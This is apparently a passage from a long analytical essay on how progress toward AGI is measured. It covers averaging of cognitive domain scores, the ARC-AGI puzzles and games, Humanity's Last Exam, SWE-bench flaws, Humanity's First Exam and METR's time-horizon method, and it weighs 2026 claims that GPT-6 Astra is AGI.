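A system with two scores of 50 gets 50 every time, while the uneven system's result falls from 50 to 10. Fourati averages the results as *p* runs from 1 down to −1 to summarise a profile, and calls this average a measure of coherence. He applied it to the domain scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

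| Model | Plain average | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati gives GPT-5's plain average as 58 per cent, a point above the total in *A Definition of AGI*, which makes little difference here. The 16 per cent is a more serious problem because it depends largely on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. With the domain scores in the earlier table, replacing GPT-5's zero with 1 per cent gives a geometric mean of 39 per cent, 0.01 per cent gives 24, and 0.0001 per cent gives 15, although no examiner could tell these levels of memory apart. Using 1 per cent would also raise the coherence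 measure from 24 to about 36.

Fourati argues that his measure is realistic because GPT-5's 24 per cent is close to the 10 to 18 per cent it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and GPT-4's 7 per cent is close to its 6 per cent on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because he uses a different benchmark for each model, and two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing. If he had chosen an easier benchmark, the plain average would have looked more realistic.

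His basic complaint still holds, as the famous case of Henry Molaison illustrates. Molaison, an American, lost the ability to form new long-term memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. An average that lets his other abilities make up for his memory would miss his need for care, the most important fact about how he could live. But a geometric mean of zero would be just as misleading, because he could hold a conversation and solve crosswords.

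The strict averages also depend on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scored 60 per cent for hearing. It got full marks for recognising speech and most of the marks for its voice, but none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean to these parts of the hearing score, 60 per cent becomes about 1 per cent. By that rule, a person with no ear for music could score close to zero for hearing.

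Hendrycks and his co-authors had anticipated part of the criticism. *A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, a comparison that fits badly with adding up scores for separate abilities. It also warns that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommends publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

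Fourati's method shows where an improvement would matter most if every ability were essential. He simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent for storing memories but is otherwise the same. The plain average rises by only 3 points, while the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55.

### Ten equal weights

The weights matter as much as the type of average. Hendrycks and his co-authors gave each domain 10 per cent to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights still favour some abilities over others. CHC theory lists three kinds of memory, so memory determines 30 per cent of the score and reasoning only 10. The table shows how the totals change when two invented sets of weights are applied to the same domain scores.

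| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | When a straight line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every domain | 27% | 57% | Early 2029 |
| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, with 20% shared by the other six | 39% | 79% | Late 2026 |
| 5% each for those four, with 80% shared by the other six | 21% | 46% | Late 2030 |

Someone who cares mainly about office work might prefer the 20 per cent weights, and someone designing a household robot might prefer the 5 per cent ones. The choice moves the projected date by four years, although the test results stay the same. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so the direction of change doesn't depend on the weights.

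### Judging a machine by human faculties

A deeper objection is that the list may be incomplete. CHC theory identifies abilities by analysing differences between people, so it can miss an ability that every healthy adult has to much the same degree. Keeping track of who one is talking to during a meeting may be such an ability. A machine could therefore get full marks on a list of this kind and still lack something that nobody thought to test because all healthy adults have it.

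The groupings may not carry over to machines either. When Ilić and Gignac looked for four groups of abilities beneath the general factor in language models, they found only one. GPT-5's results for hearing are an example of what researchers call a jagged profile, with ability far above people's on some tasks and far below it on others. A person who could transcribe a lecture without mistakes would almost certainly notice that the made-up words "tref" and "gref" rhyme. GPT-5 got full marks for transcription and none for speech sounds, so success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

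Speed is another awkward domain. GPT-5 reads, writes and does simple arithmetic quickly, which earns it 3 points, the maximum for those skills no matter how much faster it is than people. It gets nothing on seven other tests, such as reacting to a signal or drawing circles with a mouse. The resulting 30 per cent combines very fast performance on some tasks with slowness or inability on others, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 is slower than people in general.

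*A Definition of AGI* defends its list of human abilities by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a good reason to use the list to judge whether machines have matched people, but a weaker reason to use it to predict how machines will affect the economy, which the co-authors don't claim it does. They reject defining AGI as a system that can earn $100 billion in profit, a definition OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

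### Google DeepMind's profile without a total

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 avoids some of these difficulties. Its ten faculties come from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, not only from studies of how people differ. They include attention, learning, social cognition, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting a habitual response. The framework produces a profile with no total score, so no one has to decide how to weight the faculties.

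In a post that launched the framework, Burnell and colleagues add that researchers should keep the questions private. A sample of adults would do the same tasks as the machines, so the human level would be measured, whereas the AGI score uses a standard set in advance.

To produce some of the tasks needed for this testing, Google DeepMind and the data-science website Kaggle held a public competition with $200,000 in prizes and results due on 1 June 2026. It covered five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Lothian (2026), who entered a benchmark for executive functions called Optimizer Benchmark, explains in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* that the competition was held because current benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so a high score doesn't show whether a model solved a new problem or recognised an old one.

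New benchmarks supply only the tasks, and for only half of the faculties, so researchers would still need to test the human sample. Once they have the human scores, they could see how the gap has changed without waiting years, by giving the same private tasks to older models that are still available.

### The claims that AGI has arrived

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that the industry had already achieved AGI (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). The claim drew more attention in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on 3 September by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". Three days later, Huang posted that AGI had arrived.

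Brockman's statements were less definite than the slogan. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he expected people to look back in a couple of years and conclude that AGI had arrived around then, perhaps with Astra. When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left them to judge for themselves, though he said he thought Astra qualified. Goldstuck adds in *AI is now superior to humans* that OpenAI's launch page doesn't call Astra AGI.

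OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* treats this as two requirements, breadth and autonomy. GPT-6 Astra made clear progress on autonomy. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out an office process with many steps, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1 per cent. But Astra still failed more than half of the test, so the result hardly shows that it outperforms people at most paid work.

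The same launch shows that a single score can miss a large improvement. Goldstuck reports that Astra's score on AutomationBench more than doubled, but its score on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis was 61, the same as its predecessor's.

On 10 September the AGI Society, which is associated with a research conference and a journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society observes that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test of AGI exists. It therefore compares Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Besides the Turing test and standard benchmarks, the list includes:

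- the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't account for from its design
- the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house
- the robot student test, in which a machine has to enrol at a university and pass its courses
- the employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs that people do for pay.

For both the Turing test and the Lovelace test, the society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. That evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A newer model can usually do what its predecessors did, but in Jones and Bergen's experiments the same model could pass or fail the Turing test depending on its instructions. The strongest direct evidence for Astra comes from puzzles, mathematics and computer use. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0,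 which tests how well a model operates a computer. The society found that nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed components of general intelligence, so the claim is neither confirmed nor refuted on those criteria.

The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped check it. If "AGI" means one system with the full range of human abilities, the other model's proof doesn't count towards Astra's score.

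Astra's most impressive result was on ARC Prize's benchmark, but ARC Prize did not endorse the claim. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh explains that the ARC puzzles measure fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are a specific part of human ability. He doubts there will ever be a single test for something that is general by definition. He seems right about any one set of puzzles, but an exam with many parts might still work.

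Marcus accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports Marcus's view that Astra meets only one or two of ten criteria. The criteria come from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general ability. Huang and Brockman have a commercial interest in the answer, since Huang sells the chips that run Astra and Brockman sells access to it. As Aguilera Briones argues, such an interest makes a definition less suitable as a public standard, even though it doesn't make the definition false.

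The research firm Forrester thinks the critics are the ones changing the standard. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, it complains that Marcus helped to write the definition based on a well-educated adult and then switched to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. Forrester has a point, because the tasks include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, which hardly any well-educated adult can do. A machine could fail at them and still match ordinary people. But the fairer standard, based on a well-educated adult, doesn't support Forrester's headline. The last published score on it is GPT-5's 57 per cent. To meet it, Astra would need full marks in every domain, including the memory tests on which GPT-5 scored nothing.

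## Benchmarks that carry a human score

Most reports that machines have overtaken people come from benchmarks with a recorded human score. A familiar chart from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, plots each benchmark's best machine score as a percentage of the human score, which appears as a flat line at 100 per cent. One curve after another climbs to the line, crosses it and levels off. The table lists four such crossings.

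| Benchmark | What the test-taker does | Human score | Machine that passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Names the object in a photograph, with five guesses | 94.9% | 95.1%, Microsoft, February 2015 |
| SQuAD | Finds the phrase in a passage that answers a question | 82.3% | 82.4 to 82.7%, Alibaba and Microsoft, January 2018 |
| SuperGLUE | Completes eight kinds of language task | 89.8% | 90.3%, Microsoft, January 2021 |
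| GPQA Diamond | Answers PhD-level science questions | About 70% | 77%, OpenAI's o1, September 2024 |

The human score comes from a different group on each benchmark. For ImageNet, it is essentially the score of one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 photographs with an error rate of 5.1 per cent. A second volunteer labelled 258 and got 12 per cent wrong. For SQuAD, the human score is how often one crowd worker's phrase exactly matched another's, so a worker who included an extra word counted as wrong. On a more lenient measure that gives credit for overlapping words, people still led machines by nearly 3 points in January 2018.

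Dividing by the human score also changes where each curve starts and how fast it climbs, but not when it crosses the human level. For example, random guessing scores 25 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which the chart would show as 36 per cent of the human level.

### Puzzles that people find easy

Unlike the tasks in those four benchmarks, Chollet's 2019 ARC puzzles were chosen because people find them easy and machines don't. The puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, follow from his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every enclosed shape with yellow", then applies it to a new grid and must get every cell right. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. A person needs about 30 seconds for one, according to the ARC Prize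 Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). When researchers at New York University gave the puzzles to 1,729 people, the average score on the public evaluation set was 64 per cent.

Machines made little progress on these puzzles for years. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winning program solved about 20 per cent by trying combinations of handwritten operations until one fitted the examples. The best system in the 2024 contest scored 53.5 per cent by training further on each puzzle's examples before answering. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

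ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in each puzzle, so people need about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, tested the puzzles on more than 400 people without special training to make sure every puzzle was solvable. The average test-taker solved 60 per cent. The best model solved about 3 per cent in May 2025 and 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

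People are often credited with 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 because each puzzle was solved by at least one person. Machines still score below that, but in 14 months they went from 57 points behind the average test-taker to more than 32 points ahead.

Specially built systems improved almost as fast. In ARC Prize's annual contest, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, and four teams passed 85 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A small team that set out to beat these puzzles therefore did about as well as the most capable general models. Only a general model's score could be evidence of general ability, but readers can't tell from the score alone which kind of system produced it.

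### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. Each is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, using at most five keys, an undo button and a click. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. In one game, one key rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to reproduce the pattern in the top left corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 found out within six moves what both keys did but never connected them with the pattern.

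The human testers for ARC-AGI-3 were 486 members of the public. According to *VISTA* (2026), they worked in 90-minute sessions, with ten people trying each game and a limit of 20 minutes per game that they could extend to 30. ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level, and sent the rest back to their developers. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means only that at least two of ten testers completed each game, though six or more completed many of them.

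The score compares how many actions the machine and people needed. For each level that the machine completes,

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²,

where *a* is the machine's number of actions and *h* is the median among the people who completed the level. Any efficiency beyond 1.15 times the human baseline earns nothing extra. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose a machine matches people on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

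(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 47 per cent,

although it completed four levels out of five.

Squaring the ratio gives an inefficient player a very low score. A machine that needs five times as many actions as people gets 4 per cent for the level, one that needs twice as many gets 25, and one that needs the same number gets 100. Scores therefore rise slowly while a machine is much less efficient than people and quickly as it comes close to them, even if its efficiency improves steadily. This is a good reason not to judge the speed of progress from the scores or compare them with the simple percentages of ARC-AGI-1 and 2.

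The human baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, so the average person must score well below 100 per cent. Alberto claims in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90, which is hard to reconcile with the rules. Suppose six of the ten testers finish a five-level game with full marks and the other four get stuck on the last level. Four completed levels earn at most 10/15 of the marks, so the average can't exceed 87 per cent, and it would be much lower in a game that only two people finished.

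ARC Prize has also changed the baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the launch rule compared machines with the second-best of the ten players, and that by April the foundation had switched to the median of those who completed the level. If that raises *h* from 10 actions to 12, a machine that needs 20 scores 36 per cent instead of 25 without playing any better. The change hardly mattered at the time, since every model scored below 1 per cent under both rules, but it matters more for a claim that a machine has overtaken people. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize also revised five metrics after GPT-6 Astra's launch.

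### What the harness changes

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September under ARC Prize's standard conditions. The table lists some of the models in between. A harness is the software that gives a model its task during a test and manages its memory and tools.

| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
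| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

In the early failures, the models usually noticed what happened but misunderstood it. ARC Prize's analysis found that they often saw what a key did without working out what it was for, and that they mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Breakout. They could also complete a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't prevent it from finishing until the second level, where it never recovered.

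On the standard harness, a model keeps only its own notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter, as ARC Prize calls it, also keeps the model's reasoning and condenses older material when the record grows too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score increased fivefold when OpenAI used similar features.

Memory seems to matter more than how much reasoning the model does on each move. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent on the adapter. The adapter was also cheaper, since the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

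ARC Prize treats the standard result as the fair comparison between models from different companies, because they all get the same interface. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next. They would surely have played worse if they had to restart from a few notes after each move. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI ought to manage even under the standard conditions. That may be true, but it is a stricter demand than the testers had to meet.

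Chollet accepts general memory features that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost, but he rules out software written for the benchmark. The foundation's early trials support this distinction. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0 on another game with or without it. Much of the skill came from the programmers, as in Chollet's example of a chess program.

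### Fewer moves than people

On the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even once they could finish the games. Instead, the models mostly made little progress until they had worked out the rules, and then played about as efficiently as a person.

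The comparison counts only actions. A machine can reason for any length of time before each move without lowering its score, whereas the human testers had at most 30 minutes for the whole game. The money spent gives some idea of the difference. ARC Prize paid people $115 a session for roughly nine games, or about $13 a game, plus $5 for each game they completed. The run in which Astra scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Astra learned more from each move than people did, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, but its thinking cost much more.

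Researchers also disagree about what held the earlier models back. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the official benchmark, completed every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer moves than the model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) likewise argues that the results depend on perception, not planning. If so, the gap of almost 100 points in March 2026 came partly from language models' difficulty in interpreting a screen, and they were better at adapting to the unexpected than their scores suggested.

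The foundation disagrees because Opus 4.6 could play one game almost perfectly when given the right strategy and the same screen format. But that shows only that the model could read a screen once someone had told it what to look for. The rewritten games aren't conclusive either, because they imitate public games, which are deliberately easier than the private ones used for the official scores.

ARC Prize accepts that Astra has surpassed people on the foundation's measure of action efficiency, but it doesn't call the model AGI. The games have a narrow format, a fixed goal and fixed rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true outside games. The foundation had already said at launch that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. It is now looking for tests of open-ended invention and of whether AI systems can improve themselves.

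### Why every new test opens with a wide gap

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the aim of the whole series as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A game that people couldn't finish went back to its developer, and a game that machines could already finish would not have met that aim. A benchmark built this way is bound to start with people far ahead, whatever the general gap between people and machines.

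Removing the questions a machine can answer from a benchmark can create a large gap between a person and a machine of equal ability. Suppose each can answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and whether one knows an answer is independent of whether the other does. If a designer who wants a hard test for machines discards the 600 questions the machine can answer, the machine will score 0 on the remaining 400 and the person will score about 60 per cent.

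If a second machine is just as good as the first but knows different things, it also scores about 60 per cent. Its developer could report a rise from 0 to 60 per cent without having made any progress. Real models tend to know the same things, so the rise would be smaller, but the first models released after such a test usually gain something this way.

Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest case of a benchmark built like this. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 specialists and published the result in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). One question requires translating an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic dialect, and another is about tiny structures in bird anatomy. Scale Labs describes a $500,000 prize fund, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions.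 A question qualified for human review only if several leading models answered it incorrectly or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than chance.

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made about 70,000 attempts to write questions that AI models couldn't answer. About 13,000 succeeded, and 2,500 of those ended up in the exam, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The low scores were therefore intended, as University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) points out. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1 per cent and o1 about 8 per cent.

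Live Science puts specialists at about 90 per cent on questions in their own fields. No one person could score that high on the whole exam, because they would have to both read Palmyrene and know the anatomy of birds. The gap that made the headlines was therefore between a machine and a pool of a thousand specialists. Most people would get very few of the 2,500 questions right, and even o1's 8 per cent was probably higher than a typical adult would score.

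Scores have risen a long way since. In February 2026, SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* put Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 40 to 50 per cent. LLM Stats' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, later listed Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7 per cent, Meta's Muse Spark at 58.4 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 57.2. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people often mix up results on the full exam with those on its text-only questions, and results with and without tools such as web search. Web search can make a large difference on a test of obscure knowledge.

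The rise from 8 per cent to more than 50 is too large to be explained only by how the questions were selected. But the fairest comparison is between models that played no part in choosing the questions. That comparison excludes the lowest-scoring models, so it shows a smaller rise.

### Faulty questions and familiar ones

Selecting questions that machines get wrong also raises the share of questions with a faulty answer key, because machines are marked wrong on those too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a faulty key, and the models can answer 80 per cent of the other 950. The filter leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share with a faulty key rises from 5 per cent to 21 per cent. Reviewers can remove some of these, but few people are qualified to spot mistakes in the hardest questions.

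SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source software, and automated tests check whether a model has fixed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct fixes. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a flawless programmer might score only about 84 per cent.

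The audit also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass even a faulty test, because the test accepts that repair. Faulty tests therefore lower a model's score when it works out its own solutions, while contamination raises the score when it reproduces memorized ones. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may only reflect more memorization. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of programming ability.

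Keeping the questions private prevents a model from learning the answers, but not from practising on similar questions. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how this could have happened with the first two versions of ARC. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, hardly any puzzle of this type is new to the model, even though it has never seen the private ones.

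ARC Prize believes that this did happen, deliberately or not. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. ARC Prize's instructions mention neither ARC nor the colours, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC. The model must have been trained on a good deal of ARC material. Nobody knows how many points this added, so the 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 is a reliable score on that sort of puzzle but a less reliable measure of the ability to handle novelty.

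For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made its private games deliberately unlike the 25 public ones, but developers have been able to practise on the format since March 2026. The Decoder compares Claude Opus 5's results with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3. On Witness, it was level with two other models, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller. It did worse than Opus 4.8 when a Witness game combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same genre. One person's benchmark can't settle the matter or show what data Anthropic used, but more of the gains on ARC-AGI-3 are worth checking with unpublicised tests of the same skill.

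### Being able to do a task and doing it every time

Benchmarks usually record whether a model got each question right on one attempt. Google DeepMind took a different approach in November 2026 with Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 simple prompts. In one, the test-taker sees a group of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, they must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

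Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, arranged the prompts in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three close variants. They gave the exam to 18 models, repeated the questions and scored the answers in several ways:

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96 to 98% |
| Can solve the family's task at least once | 100% |
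| Solves it consistently, across repeats and variants | 80.5 to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score on the strictest measure, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). A few days earlier, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (TecStudio, 2026) reported that the model had scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. At the low end, one model could solve nearly every family at least once but solved only 18.6 per cent of them consistently.

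The leading models can do these tasks and usually get them right, which is enough for someone who will check the answer but not for a process that runs unattended. At a 3 per cent error rate, a job with 20 such steps goes wrong 46 per cent of the time if the errors are independent. Vision accounts for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than it did with text.

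This exam also has a selection effect. Each original question had to look absurdly easy to a person, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. A failure rate of 8 per cent on such questions is weak evidence of how often the same model fails on everyday questions. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes for finding more tasks of this kind, so any later questions will come from the same sort of search.

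Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete, which is a much weaker standard than getting them right every time. People make careless mistakes too. In Baby Vision, another benchmark of simple visual tasks that *VISTA* describes, 16 adults with university degrees solved 95 per cent of the mazes and 89.5 per cent of the puzzles that involve tracing a line from one end to the other. Someone with a 95 per cent chance of solving each maze, and whose mistakes were independent, would solve four in a row only 81 per cent of the time. Showing that people are more reliable than GPT-6.2 Astra on the First Exam would require giving them the same repeated questions and counting a family as solved only if they answered every question in it correctly.

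## Human working time and paid work as units

Each benchmark has its own scale, so 60 per cent on one can't be compared with 60 per cent on another. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, chose a unit that doesn't depend on a benchmark's scale, the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this unit to define a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent.

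### From stopwatch to time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks, nearly all in software. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. METR calculates a time horizon in four steps:

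1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would.
2. The model attempts each task several times, using software that lets it run programs and read files.
3. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
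4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

With natural logarithms, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.8.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
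| 12 seconds | 99% |
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 10.6 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% |
| 8 hours | 16% |

The 80 per cent horizon is less than a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon because the curve is shallow. With a steeper curve, at a β of 4, the 80 per cent horizon would be 42 minutes. Real models have shallow curves, and Kwa and colleagues found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's first results for GPT-5, which were an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

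The curve is shallow because a task's difficulty for a model depends on more than how long it takes people. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When a model has a 50 per cent chance of success at a given task length, the outcome therefore depends mostly on which task is picked.

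The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long a model can work unaided. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

### How fast the horizon has grown

| Model | Date | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
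| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first two figures predate March 2026, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter. They also come from an enlarged task suite that METR introduced in January 2026. On the original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, with an interval of about one to four and a half hours, so changing the tasks alone raised its estimate by more than half.

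Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 is wider still, from 5 to 66 hours. Taken at face value, the estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 imply that the horizon doubled every three and a half months between the two models. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, the doubling time was about a year, and if it is 66 hours, about six weeks. This calculation treats GPT-5's value as exact, but it shows why one impressive new model is poor evidence that progress has sped up.

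Trends fitted to many models are steadier than the time horizon estimated for any one model. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend's slope because a suite with too many easy tasks would inflate every model's horizon but affect the slope less. Even so, published estimates of the doubling time differ by a factor of three.

| Estimate | Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Leading models from 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166 to 240) |
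| Kwa and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | About 70 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Enlarged suite, models since 2019 | About 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Enlarged suite, models since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Enlarged suite, models since 2024 | 89 days |

The SWE-bench doubling time is probably too short. It relies on estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who already knows the code, and these estimates are too low for the easiest tasks. Weak models mainly solve those tasks, so their time horizons are underestimated and later growth looks faster than it was.

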